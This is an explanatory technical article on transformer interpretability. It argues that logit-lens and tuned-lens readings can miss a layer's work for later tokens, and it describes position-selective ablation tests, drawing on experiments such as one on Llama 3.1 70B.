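# Transformer layers that work for later tokens: why lens readings miss them and how to test for them

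## What a layer's output is used for in a transformer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are units of text, usually words or pieces of words. The network is a stack of layers that share one design but have different weights. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks produce their outputs, often want to know what a particular layer contributes. So do engineers who hope to make a model cheaper to run by removing some layers.

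A popular way to check what a layer does is to decode the model's internal state just before and just after the layer into next-token predictions. This decoding covers only one token at a time, so it can miss work the layer does for later tokens. If the two predictions are nearly the same, the layer seems to do little, even though later tokens may use its output.

### The path of one token

A transformer with $L$ layers processes a text of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ by keeping a separate vector for each position $t$, which each layer updates. The vector starts as the token's embedding $h_t^0$, a row from a learned table, and is written $h_t^l$ after layer $l$. For example, Hugging Face's *Llama* documentation gives default settings of 32,000 possible tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers, which are close to those of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

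Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block adds its result to the running vector. In most current models each block also normalises its input first, which brings the vector to a standard scale. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the steps for models of this kind. With the layers numbered as above, they are:

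$$a_t^l = \text{Attention}_l\big(\text{Norm}(h_1^{l-1}), \ldots, \text{Norm}(h_t^{l-1})\big)$$

$$m_t^l = \text{FeedForward}_l\big(\text{Norm}(h_t^{l-1} + a_t^l)\big)$$

$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and carries information between all the layers. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

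The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Without attention, a model could do little more than learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Attention runs in several parallel heads (32 in the Llama settings above, each working with vectors of 128 numbers). A head in layer $l$ computes a query, a key and a value at every position:

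$$q_t^l = W_Q^l\,\text{Norm}(h_t^{l-1}), \qquad k_t^l = W_K^l\,\text{Norm}(h_t^{l-1}), \qquad v_t^l = W_V^l\,\text{Norm}(h_t^{l-1})$$

It then takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $t$, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, which a further matrix $W_O^l$ maps back to the width of the residual stream:

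$$\alpha_{t,j}^l = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_t^l \cdot k_j^l / \sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp\!\big(q_t^l \cdot k_i^l / \sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad \text{head}_t^l = W_O^l \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}^l\, v_j^l$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Roughly, the key at position $j$ determines how much a later position attends to it, and the value determines what that position receives. (Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, but this doesn't affect anything below.) The sums stop at $t$, so information only flows forward through the text. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, enforces this by setting the score of every position after $t$ to minus infinity.

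After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The result is one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_t = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_t^L)\big)$$

This $p_t$ is the model's prediction at position $t$, its guess about the token at $t+1$.

### Two routes out of a layer

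Write $\Delta_t^l = a_t^l + m_t^l$ for everything layer $l$ adds at position $t$. This is the layer's output there. Since each layer only adds, the final vector is a plain sum:

$$h_t^L = h_t^0 + \Delta_t^1 + \Delta_t^2 + \cdots + \Delta_t^L$$

One use of $\Delta_t^l$ is in the prediction at $t$, which it affects both directly and indirectly. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as a sum with a separate term for each attention head and each feed-forward block, leaving the final normalisation aside. The indirect effect comes through the higher layers at position $t$, each of which takes in a vector that contains $\Delta_t^l$ and may compute something different as a result.

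The other route is through attention from later positions. Higher layers also compute keys and values at $t$ from the same vector, and positions after $t$ attend to them. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) starts from the observation that the vector at a given token and layer serves both that token's own processing and the attention of future tokens. It also notes that a layer can access earlier tokens only through their keys and values. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which a model's components communicate, across positions as well as layers.

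The architecture doesn't require a layer to use both routes equally. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and a layer can write in directions that have little effect on the prediction at $t$ but that the key and value matrices in higher layers pick up. Elhage and colleagues preferred the name "residual stream" to the older "embedding" partly because they believed that models often use part of the vector for tokens other than the current one.

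### When a later token can read the output

Layer $l$ computes its keys $k_t^l$ and values $v_t^l$ from $h_t^{l-1}$, the vector that enters the layer. The layer's output $\Delta_t^l$ is added afterwards, so it first affects the next layer's keys and values, $k_t^{l+1}$ and $v_t^{l+1}$. Later positions can therefore read it only from layer $l+1$ on.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, express the same constraint as a set. When the model computes the vector at position $t$ and layer $l$, the earlier states within reach are

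$$\mathcal{R}(t, l) = \{(t', l') : t' < t,\; l' < l\}$$

In other words, a layer can draw on earlier positions only as the layers beneath it left them.

In a 32-layer model, the output of layer 20 at a given position can enter the keys and values of twelve higher layers at that position. The output of layer 31 can enter those of only one layer, and the output of layer 32 can enter none. Some decline towards the top of the stack therefore follows from the architecture, and this may partly explain an experiment's finding that late layers matter little to later tokens. However, a single layer's keys and values can still carry a lot of information, so the number of layers an output can reach doesn't measure how much information it passes on.

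The last layer is the extreme case, because its output goes into $h_t^L$, which the model uses only to compute $p_t$. If the next token is already in the text, as it is within a prompt, $p_t$ doesn't affect any later token, and so neither does the last layer's output at that position. This holds exactly, for any weights and any text.

Later tokens do read the last layer's keys and values, which are computed from $h_t^{L-1}$. Removing the whole layer at a prompt token, including its keys and values, may well change later predictions. That change would come from the missing keys and values, so it would not be evidence that later tokens use the layer's output.

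Software developers have used this to make models run faster. ochafik (2023) proposed that llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, drop every position except the final one after the last layer has stored its keys and values for the prompt. The change made a 7-billion-parameter model about 4% faster on an ordinary processor. Very small models, which have fewer layers, gained 15–25%.

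The one other way a late layer can influence later tokens is through the text itself. During generation, the model picks a token from $p_t$ and feeds it in at the next position. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, count this as the second of two channels between positions, and the only one that leads from high layers back to low ones. This channel is very narrow, because a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

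So a result that first appears in a late layer can come too late for earlier layers to use. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues of questions that take two steps of reasoning, where a model sometimes completes the first step with too few layers left for the second. Feeding the vector from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of those failures.

Both papers describe designs meant to get around the restriction. Wang and colleagues combine the last layer's vector from one generated token with the input for the next, and Tirosh and colleagues do much the same with the output distribution. The last layer's output therefore does reach later tokens during generation. Both designs can still process a prompt in a single ordinary pass, in which case the last layer's output at prompt tokens before the last one does not reach later tokens.

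### Prefill and decode

When writing a reply, a model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step. Each position depends only on itself and the positions before it, so its keys and values don't change as the text grows. The model therefore usually computes them once and stores them in the KV cache, a technique that *Prompt Cache* (2023) credits to Pope and colleagues (2022). With the Llama settings above, the cache holds 4,096 numbers for keys and 4,096 for values per token in each layer, or about 262,000 numbers per token across all layers.

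*TokenGate* (2026), a paper on making prefill more efficient, defines the two phases of running the model. During prefill, the model processes the entire prompt and stores every layer's keys and values in a cache. During decode, it produces one token per step, attending to the cache and adding to it.

A transformer uses the same layers differently in prefill and decoding. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the purpose of prefill is to build up the context in the cache before the model generates tokens. *POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model only has to encode a prompt token for later use, but in the decode phase it must both encode each token and predict the next one.

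In a prompt of $N$ tokens, any predictions $p_1, \ldots, p_{N-1}$ that the model computes are discarded, because the user has already supplied the tokens being predicted. Many programs never compute them. Hugging Face's software has a setting that restricts the logits to the last token. According to its documentation, generation needs no others, and the memory saving becomes significant for long texts. Only $p_N$ is used, because it gives the first token of the reply. The last prompt token is therefore a boundary case. The method of He and colleagues, which skips some layers during prefill, treats this token as the first step of decode so that it still passes through the full model.

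In ordinary use, the model discards its predictions at every prompt token except the last, so decoding a prediction at an earlier token means examining something the model doesn't use. The layers' computation at those earlier tokens can affect the reply only through the key-value cache.

A layer that improves next-token predictions does so throughout the prompt, even when those predictions go unused. This is because training normally scores the prediction at every position, and the model uses the same weights to process the prompt and to generate text. Some applications also use every prediction, such as measuring the probability a model assigns to a given text.

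### Reading a prediction from the middle of the stack

The decoding methods that make some layers look idle go by the name of lenses. Comparing what they produce requires a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, and $p$ gives them 90% and 10% while $q$ gives them 50% each, then $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is 0.37 nats. The order matters, since swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.51 nats.

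The simplest lens is the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trace it to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who introduced it in 2020, and they show how it follows from the additive structure of the model. Seen from layer $l$, the final logits at position $t$ are

$$W_U\,\text{Norm}\big(h_t^l + \Delta_t^{l+1} + \cdots + \Delta_t^L\big)$$

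The logit lens sets all the remaining outputs to zero and decodes what is there already:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_t^l) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_t^l)$$

A softmax turns this into a distribution over the next token, called the reading $r_t^l$. At the last layer, the reading is the model's actual prediction. nostalgebraist tried the method on GPT-2, where the readings move fairly steadily towards the final prediction from layer to layer.

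The logit lens does less well on other models. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers its top guess was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readings systematically favoured some tokens over others. Averaged over many positions, they differed from the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits (around 3 nats) at most layers. This may be partly because higher layers add much the same thing whatever the input, which the lens leaves out, and partly because the model represents the same information differently at different depths.

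Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_l$ and a learned vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_t^l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_t^l + b_l)$$

The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, so as to minimise the average of

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, \text{softmax}(\text{TunedLens}_l(h_t^l))\big)$$

The resulting readings were closer to the final output and much less biased. The target in this formula is $p_t$, the prediction at the position the vector comes from. The formula does not use tokens after $t+1$.

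Belrose and colleagues call the series of readings at one position, from the first layer to the last, a prediction trajectory. They think of each layer as slightly revising a provisional guess. If that is right, it is natural to judge a layer by how much it changes the reading. Researchers now use lens results as evidence about what layers do.

Csordás and colleagues, for example, applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level mathematics problems. They measured the KL divergence between each layer's reading and the final prediction, and the overlap between their top five tokens. The divergence fell and the overlap rose sharply from around the middle of the network, which they took as support for the view that the second half mostly refines the current prediction. They also drew on experiments in which they skipped layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*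 (2025) applies the same two lens measures across the Qwen-2.5 family, again alongside other tests. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) uses the tuned lens similarly on models of protein sequences, and concludes that their later layers mainly adjust confidence and seldom change the top guess.

All three plot how far each reading is from the final prediction. A flat stretch in such a curve is easy to misread, because two successive readings can be equally far from the final prediction and still be quite different from each other. A more direct measure of what happens across layer $l$ is the divergence between the readings on either side of it, $D_{\text{KL}}(r_t^l \,\|\, r_t^{l-1})$. If this is close to zero, the layer is lens-idle at position $t$.

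To find out whether a lens-idle layer does anything, one has to change its output and see what happens. Suppose we alter the output of layer $l$ at position $t$, keep the text fixed, and run the rest of the model. Let $p$ be the original predictions and $\tilde p$ the predictions after the change. The own-token effect is the change in prediction at the same position, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, \tilde p_t)$. The later-token effect is the change at later positions, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{t'} \,\|\, \tilde p_{t'})$ for $t' > t$. We keep the text fixed because the change at $t$ could otherwise lead the model to write a different token, which would itself alter everything after it.

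A lens does not exactly measure even the own-token effect, because it stops at layer $l$, whereas in the experiment the higher layers at $t$ still run and may build on what layer $l$ wrote. Changing only the last layer's output at a prompt token cannot change any later prediction, so an experiment that finds a later-token effect in that case has a bug.

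## Why a layer can look idle through a lens and still be working

A lens reading can stay the same across a layer even though the model depends on what the layer does. Researchers also score lens readings in several ways, so a layer can look idle by one score and active by another.

### How to score a reading

The divergence between the lens readings before and after a layer is nonzero whenever the probabilities change, even if the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

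The more common curve, which plots the divergence from the final prediction, can stay flat across a layer that changes the reading a lot. Suppose the final prediction gives three possible tokens 60%, 20% and 20%. The reading is 20%, 60% and 20% before a layer, and 20%, 20% and 60% after it. Both readings are 0.44 nats from the final prediction, so the curve is flat and the layer looks idle, even though it changed the top guess from the second token to the third and the two readings are 0.44 nats from each other.

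Other scores, like the top-five overlap that Csordás and colleagues measured, use only the top of the ranking. Belrose and colleagues define a text's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top guess stops changing, so every layer above that depth is idle by definition. These scores don't measure confidence. If a layer raises the leading token's probability from 40% to 90%, the top guess stays the same.

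Looking at both kinds of score together, as *From Words to Amino Acids* does, is therefore useful. If the divergence from the final prediction is already low and the top guess already right in early layers, later layers mostly sharpen a prediction the model has formed. If the divergence stays high and the top guess wrong, later layers are still changing the prediction.

Late layers can also make a prediction less sharp. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories ending in an incomplete sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and applied the logit lens at the last token. In every model they tried, from 120 million to 14 billion parameters, some layer about two-thirds of the way up gave very high probability to words for family relations. In almost all of them, this probability then dipped in the final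 layers and the readings became more spread out. A layer that spreads out a prediction without reordering it looks active by a KL score but idle by a top-token score.

In one model, Phi-4-Reasoning, the top guess changed too. On the longest stories, up to 50% of the top guesses were correct at intermediate layers, but only 10% at the last layer. Curth and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was trained to expect. Whatever the cause, the layers with the best answers would look unfinished because their guesses differ from the final prediction.

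A layer that does a lot at only one position in a hundred will also look nearly idle when its readings are averaged over all positions.

### What an unchanged reading can mean

Suppose the reading at position $t$ really does stay the same across layer $l$, whichever score one uses. There are three possible explanations:

- The layer did nothing, or wrote something that no other part of the model uses.
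- It wrote something that higher layers at the same position use. The prediction at $t$ depends on this, but the reading changes only further up, once a higher layer has turned it into a preference for some token.
- It wrote something that other positions read through attention. The prediction at $t$ may not depend on it at all.

A layer's output can also serve both later tokens and higher layers at its own position. Well-known examples of work for later tokens include induction heads, which help a model continue a phrase it has seen before, and recall of facts about a subject named earlier in the text.

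The logit lens can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because its reading depends only on the vector $h_t^l$ and the unembedding, while the explanations differ in what the higher layers do with that vector. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, prove a simple version of this for attention heads. They score a head by how far its output points along the unembedding vector of the correct answer. Any part of the output at right angles to that vector adds zero to the score, however large it is, so a head that writes only at right angles gets the same score as one that writes nothing.

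### An example with three coordinates

A toy model has two tokens in its vocabulary, A and B, and three coordinates in its residual stream. The unembedding uses the first coordinate as the logit for A and the second as the logit for B, and it does not use the third. For now, the model has no normalisation.

At an earlier token, the vector is $(2, 0, 0)$, so the probability of A in the reading is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. A layer then adds 3 to the third coordinate, making the vector $(2, 0, 3)$. The reading is still 0.88, so the layer is lens-idle by every score above.

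At a later token, the vector is $(1, 1, 0)$, which gives A and B a probability of 0.50 each. In a higher layer, an attention head at this later token attends only to the earlier token and copies its third coordinate into the first coordinate here. The logits go from $(1, 1)$ to $(4, 1)$, and the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.95. To get the later-token effect of the idle-looking layer, compare the full model's prediction with the one it makes when that layer's write is missing:

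$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{t'} \,\|\, \tilde p_{t'}) = 0.953 \ln\frac{0.953}{0.5} + 0.047 \ln\frac{0.047}{0.5} \approx 0.50 \text{ nats}$$

The own-token effect is zero. The table gives the probability of A in three models that have this layer and differ only in what the rest of the model does with the third coordinate.

| What uses the third coordinate | Reading at the earlier token, before and after the layer | Final prediction at the earlier token, without and with the write | Final prediction at the later token, without and with the write |
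|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| A higher layer at the same token, which adds it to the first coordinate | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.99 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| A head at the later token, which copies it into the first coordinate | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.95 |

The logit lens gives the same pair of readings in every row. Measuring the size of the write wouldn't distinguish the rows either, since the layer adds 3 each time.

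Real models normalise the vector before the unembedding, which makes the coordinates affect one another. RMS normalisation, the usual kind in recent models, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries:

$$\text{Norm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{(h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2)/3}}$$

For $(2, 0, 0)$ the divisor is 1.15, so the logits are $(1.73, 0)$ and A has a probability of 0.85. For $(2, 0, 3)$ the divisor is 2.08, so the logits shrink to $(0.96, 0)$ and the probability of A falls to 0.72. The unembedding ignores the third coordinate, but a large value there increases the divisor, which shrinks the other coordinates. A is still the top token, so the layer looks idle by a top-token score. The KL divergence between the two readings is about 0.05 nats, so whether the layer looks idle by that measure depends on the threshold.

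### Real writes that the unembedding barely reads

Some neurons (single entries in the intermediate vector of a feed-forward block) in real models change confidence in this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last layer that have large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding maps about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream to nearly zero, and these neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

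To test how such neurons affect the model's loss, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each one at its average value and measured the change in loss, once as normal and once with the scale of the final normalisation held constant. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed a lot for the six neurons of interest, which means much of their effect came through the normalisation. In Llama 2 7B, fixing neurons of this kind changed how spread out the predictions were but seldom changed the top token. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirms the mechanism. In models without the normalisation, fixing the three strongest such neurons made almost no difference to the loss.

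These neurons are in the last layer, so their output at a prompt token can't reach later tokens. They show that a top-token score can miss work on the current prediction.

Lower layers can use similar directions for later tokens. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the 5% of directions that Llama 2's unembedding reads most weakly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the fourth layer's feed-forward block writes a very large vector at the first token, almost entirely in these directions. Later tokens attend heavily to that position. The vector stays there until the last few layers replace it with a next-token prediction. When Cancedda removed the weakly read directions from that block's output, the model's predictions became much worse throughout the text.

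Cancedda's experiments pointed to models using such directions to make the first token an attention sink. A head's attention weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to attend somewhere, and it can put the surplus on the first token. Removing the weakly read part of the vectors at the first token alone did comparable harm, but swapping that part between different texts did not, as long as the first token kept its own. This explanation is simpler than the one Cancedda had considered, that models use these directions to keep long-range information from interfering with the next prediction.

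This is real work for later tokens, but it carries no information about the text, because the first token in these experiments was always the same marker. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found extremely large values at the first position in nearly all the models it examined, whatever the token there, and describes a similar process at full stops and line breaks. Tests for later-token effects should therefore examine the first token separately, because the sink may otherwise hide the other effects.

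### Why training the lens does not solve the problem

The tuned lens helps with part of the problem. In the table row where a higher layer at the same token adds the third coordinate to the first, a tuned lens can learn to do that addition early. If the lower layer writes different amounts to the third coordinate in different texts, the reading will then change at that lower layer.

Work for later tokens is another matter, because of the target the lens trains on. Let $c$ be the value of some direction in $h_t^l$, such as the third coordinate, and let $w_v$ be the amount by which the lens raises the logit of token $v$ for each unit of $c$. Write $q_t$ for the lens's reading. Leaving normalisation aside, the training loss changes with $w_v$ as follows:

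$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_v}\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(q_t(v) - p_t(v)\big)\, c\,\big]$$

The bracket on the right is the lens's remaining error about token $v$ at position $t$. If the lens gives $c$ no weight, is fitted as well as possible to everything else, and this average is zero for every token, then training will leave the weight on $c$ at zero. Because the loss is convex, no other weight would do better. The formula doesn't include the tokens after $t+1$, so how much they depend on $c$ doesn't affect this weight.

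A tuned lens can hide a write that the logit lens detects. Suppose higher layers in the example clear the third coordinate before the end, as the late layers of Llama 2 do with the sink. The final prediction at the earlier token is then 0.85. The logit lens reading drops from 0.85 to 0.72 after the write, but a tuned lens gets closer to the final prediction by setting the third coordinate to zero. This returns the reading to 0.85 and removes the only trace of the write. If instead nothing clears the coordinate and the layer adds 3 in every text, the tuned lens below the layer can learn to add the 3 in advance through its constant $b_l$. The reading is then 0.72 both before and after the layer, so the layer again looks idle.

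The exception is information that helps predict both the next token and later ones. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the model needs the information that "keys" is plural to predict the verb several words later. That information also makes some words more likely directly after "keys", so a tuned lens may well pick it up.

A good deal of information seems to get through this way. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed image-reading models a scene and asked whether it contained a particular object. They then trained simple predictors to recover other facts about the scene from the tuned lens's logits for "Yes" and "No", two numbers per layer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the predicted number of other objects in the scene was off by 1.13 on average, although the question was not about that number. The error was 0.60 when predicting from the best layer of the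 residual stream and 1.78 when predicting from the final logits for the same two tokens, against a baseline of 2.00.

So the tuned lens keeps some information that the answer doesn't need, though it loses a lot. A trained predictor can also use differences in the logits that are far too small to noticeably change a KL score, so a layer may add such information and still look idle through the lens.

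Next-token probabilities, the usual target of a lens, can leave out information about later tokens. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, prompted six language models with sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Predicting such a process as well as possible requires tracking a belief state $\eta$, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. A fixed matrix $M$ turns the belief state into next-token probabilities, $p = \eta M$, but different belief states can give the same $p$. For example, two hidden states might both emit A or B with equal probability, but one always leads to C afterwards and the other to D, so the next-token probabilities alone are not enough to predict whether C or D is coming.

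Linear probes could read the belief state from the models' residual streams, explaining between 83% and 99% of its variance at the best layer. For two of the four families of processes, they did better than probes given the true next-token probabilities, so the models held information that no next-token prediction could contain. Balcells and colleagues also trained tuned lenses to match the process's true probabilities instead of the model's own output. In most cases, these lenses predicted the process better than the model did. The residual stream evidently contained useful information that a lens trained in the usual way isn't trained to extract. It remains unresolved whether this extra information affects predictions at later positions.

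The training target should be least helpful where the model's next-token prediction matters least, such as at image positions. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million image tokens. The tuned lenses beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one model and did worse than it on the other three. The paper's own method did far better than both lenses on all four models. Other methods, such as the Jacobian lens, also try to read what a layer has stored for later tokens.

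Belrose and colleagues' tests show a gap between what affects the lens and what affects the model. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they erased one direction of the residual stream at a time and measured the effect on both. The two effects were closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered for the lens also mattered for the model. However, even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. That is very little for a single direction, but a layer can write in many at once. Because they erased each direction at all positions together, the experiment can't show how much of this change came from later tokens and how much from higher layers at the same position.

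A tuned lens can also miss work a layer does for the current position. Gema and colleagues point out that an affine map can't reproduce a feed-forward block, because the block is nonlinear. If a head's output points towards the answer only after a higher feed-forward block has transformed it, the head scores low even with the tuned lens, like a head that has no effect. They also say the tuned lens can correct for attention in higher layers. That seems overstated, since attention weights change with the text and a fixed map can capture only their typical effect.

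*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, also warns that training each layer's reading to resemble the final output may hide the intermediate steps. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens for this reason. They wanted to know how close the vector already was to giving the answer, whereas the tuned lens estimates what the vector will become after further processing.

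### When the reading moves but nothing uses the change

A layer can also change the reading without doing useful work. For example, nothing uses the last layer's output at any prompt token except the final one, however much the layer changes the reading.

Later layers may undo the change. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that the top token in a middle layer may not survive to the end, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found attention heads in a four-layer model that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that about 90% of one head's output was removed this way. Decoding that head's output directly would greatly overstate its effect on the final prediction.

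In the three-coordinate model, this would be a layer that adds 3 to the first coordinate, followed by a higher layer that subtracts it again. The probability of A goes from 0.88 to 0.99 and back, and the final prediction at that token is the same as if neither layer had run. The write may still have been useful, because while the 3 was there, layers in between could have used it and attention at later tokens could have read it. A model may clear a direction because it is no longer needed and the space can be used for something else.

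Both papers on erasure therefore favour pairing direct readings with activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with the one from another run and records what changes. But patching one component at a time can miss work that other components duplicate. Gema and colleagues compared their lens-like scores with patching in two models, and the two methods agreed on only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. In the Gemma model, several first-layer heads scored high but had little effect when patched. Either the rest of the model cancels what those heads write or other heads do the same job, and Gema and colleagues could not tell which. When they disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B together, the model's score on questions about a long text fell from 0.40 to zero.

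## Skipping a layer at earlier tokens and measuring the effect on later ones

The usual test of whether a model needs a layer is an ablation, which removes the layer at every position and measures how much the predictions change. This combines two effects. The prediction at a token may change because the layer no longer acts on that token, or because earlier tokens no longer contain what the layer would have written there. To separate these effects, one has to skip the layer at only some positions.

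### Four runs for one layer

Choose a layer and a token whose prediction you want to measure. Keep the text fixed and run the model four times:

- with the layer in place everywhere
- skipping it only at the measured token, which gives the own-token effect
- skipping it only at the tokens before the measured one, which gives the later-token effect
- skipping it at both.

An ordinary ablation compares the first run with the last. The last run is still worth doing because the two separate effects may not add up to the joint effect. In the layers above, the measured token's queries depend on what the skipped layer wrote at that token, while the keys and values from earlier tokens depend on what it wrote at those tokens. If a head depends on both, removing either one is enough to stop it from working.

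The three-coordinate model from before can show this. The layer still adds 3 to the third coordinate at the earlier token, and a higher head still copies that 3 into the first coordinate at the later token. The layer now also adds 1 to the first coordinate at the later token. The table gives the logit of A minus the logit of B at the later token. In the second version, the head copies the 3 only if the layer has also added the 1 at the later token.

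| Where the model skips the layer | Head always fetches | Head fetches only if the layer ran at the later token |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4 | 4 |
| Later token only | 3 | 0 |
| Earlier token only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

With $g$ for this difference, the interaction is the joint drop minus the two separate drops:

$$(g - g_{\text{both}}) - (g - g_{\text{own}}) - (g - g_{\text{earlier}}) = g_{\text{own}} + g_{\text{earlier}} - g - g_{\text{both}}$$

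It is 0 in the first version and −3 in the second, where each skip on its own already loses the same 3.

KL divergence is a poor scale for this calculation. In the first version the three effects are 0.01, 0.24 and 0.60 nats, so the joint effect is more than twice the sum of the other two, even though nothing interacts. It is better to measure the size of each effect with KL and the interaction with a difference between two logits, such as those of the model's top two tokens.

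Measuring every token this way takes many runs. A common shortcut is to skip the layer at every token up to some split position and measure all the later tokens in one run. But the tokens between the split and a distant measured token still go through the layer, and they may supply some of what the skipped tokens no longer provide. The shortcut can then understate how much a distant token depends on the layer.

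A simple way to check the code is to compare the layer's own input and output at the measured token with those from the normal run. They must match if the model skips only the layer's output, and only at earlier tokens, because the layer takes information about earlier tokens only from the outputs of the layers beneath it, which the skip doesn't change.

### The experiment on Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test. They used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They focused on math because earlier studies had found that performance on math was especially sensitive to removing layers.

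They first skipped a layer $s$ at every position and measured how much the output of each higher layer $l$ changed, relative to its normal size:

$$\frac{\|\Delta_t^l - \tilde\Delta_t^l\|_2}{\|\Delta_t^l\|_2}$$

Here $\tilde\Delta_t^l$ is the output of layer $l$ in the altered run. They took the largest value over all positions and problems, and also recorded the largest change in the output probabilities, $\|p_t - \tilde p_t\|_2$.

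Skipping a layer in the first half changed what the higher layers computed much more than skipping one in the second half did. But layers in the second half mattered about as much for the predictions as those in the first, so they do important work that other layers make little use of.

Next, they sampled a split position $k$ in each text, skipped the layer only at positions up to $k$, and measured only the positions after it:

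$$\tilde h_t^s = \tilde h_t^{s-1} \quad \text{for } t \le k$$

Apart from a few layers at the very top, layers in the second half of the network now had almost no effect on the layers above them. The second half also affected later predictions much less than the first half did. The exceptions at the top are surprising, because their outputs can enter the keys and values of very few layers. This may be because layer outputs shrink relative to the residual stream around the middle of the network but grow again in the last few layers.

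Of the four runs, Csordás and colleagues did the one that skips the layer at both the earlier tokens and the measured token, and the one that skips it at earlier tokens only. For layers in the second half of the model, these are nearly enough to locate the layer's effect. The joint effect on predictions is large and the effect on later tokens is small, so most of the layer's effect must come from what it does at the measured token, alone or in combination with what it writes at earlier tokens. For layers in the first half, both effects are large, so these runs don't show how much the layer's computation at the measured token matters.

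Csordás and colleagues then compared these results with the logit lens. The lens readings began to approach the final prediction at about the depth where the influence on later tokens faded, so the layers that mattered most to later tokens were mainly below that depth. Someone judging layers by their progress towards the final prediction would have ranked the upper layers above the lower ones, even though the lower ones had more influence on later tokens. But this comparison is between two broad regions of the network, and they didn't pick out individual lens-idle layers and test them.

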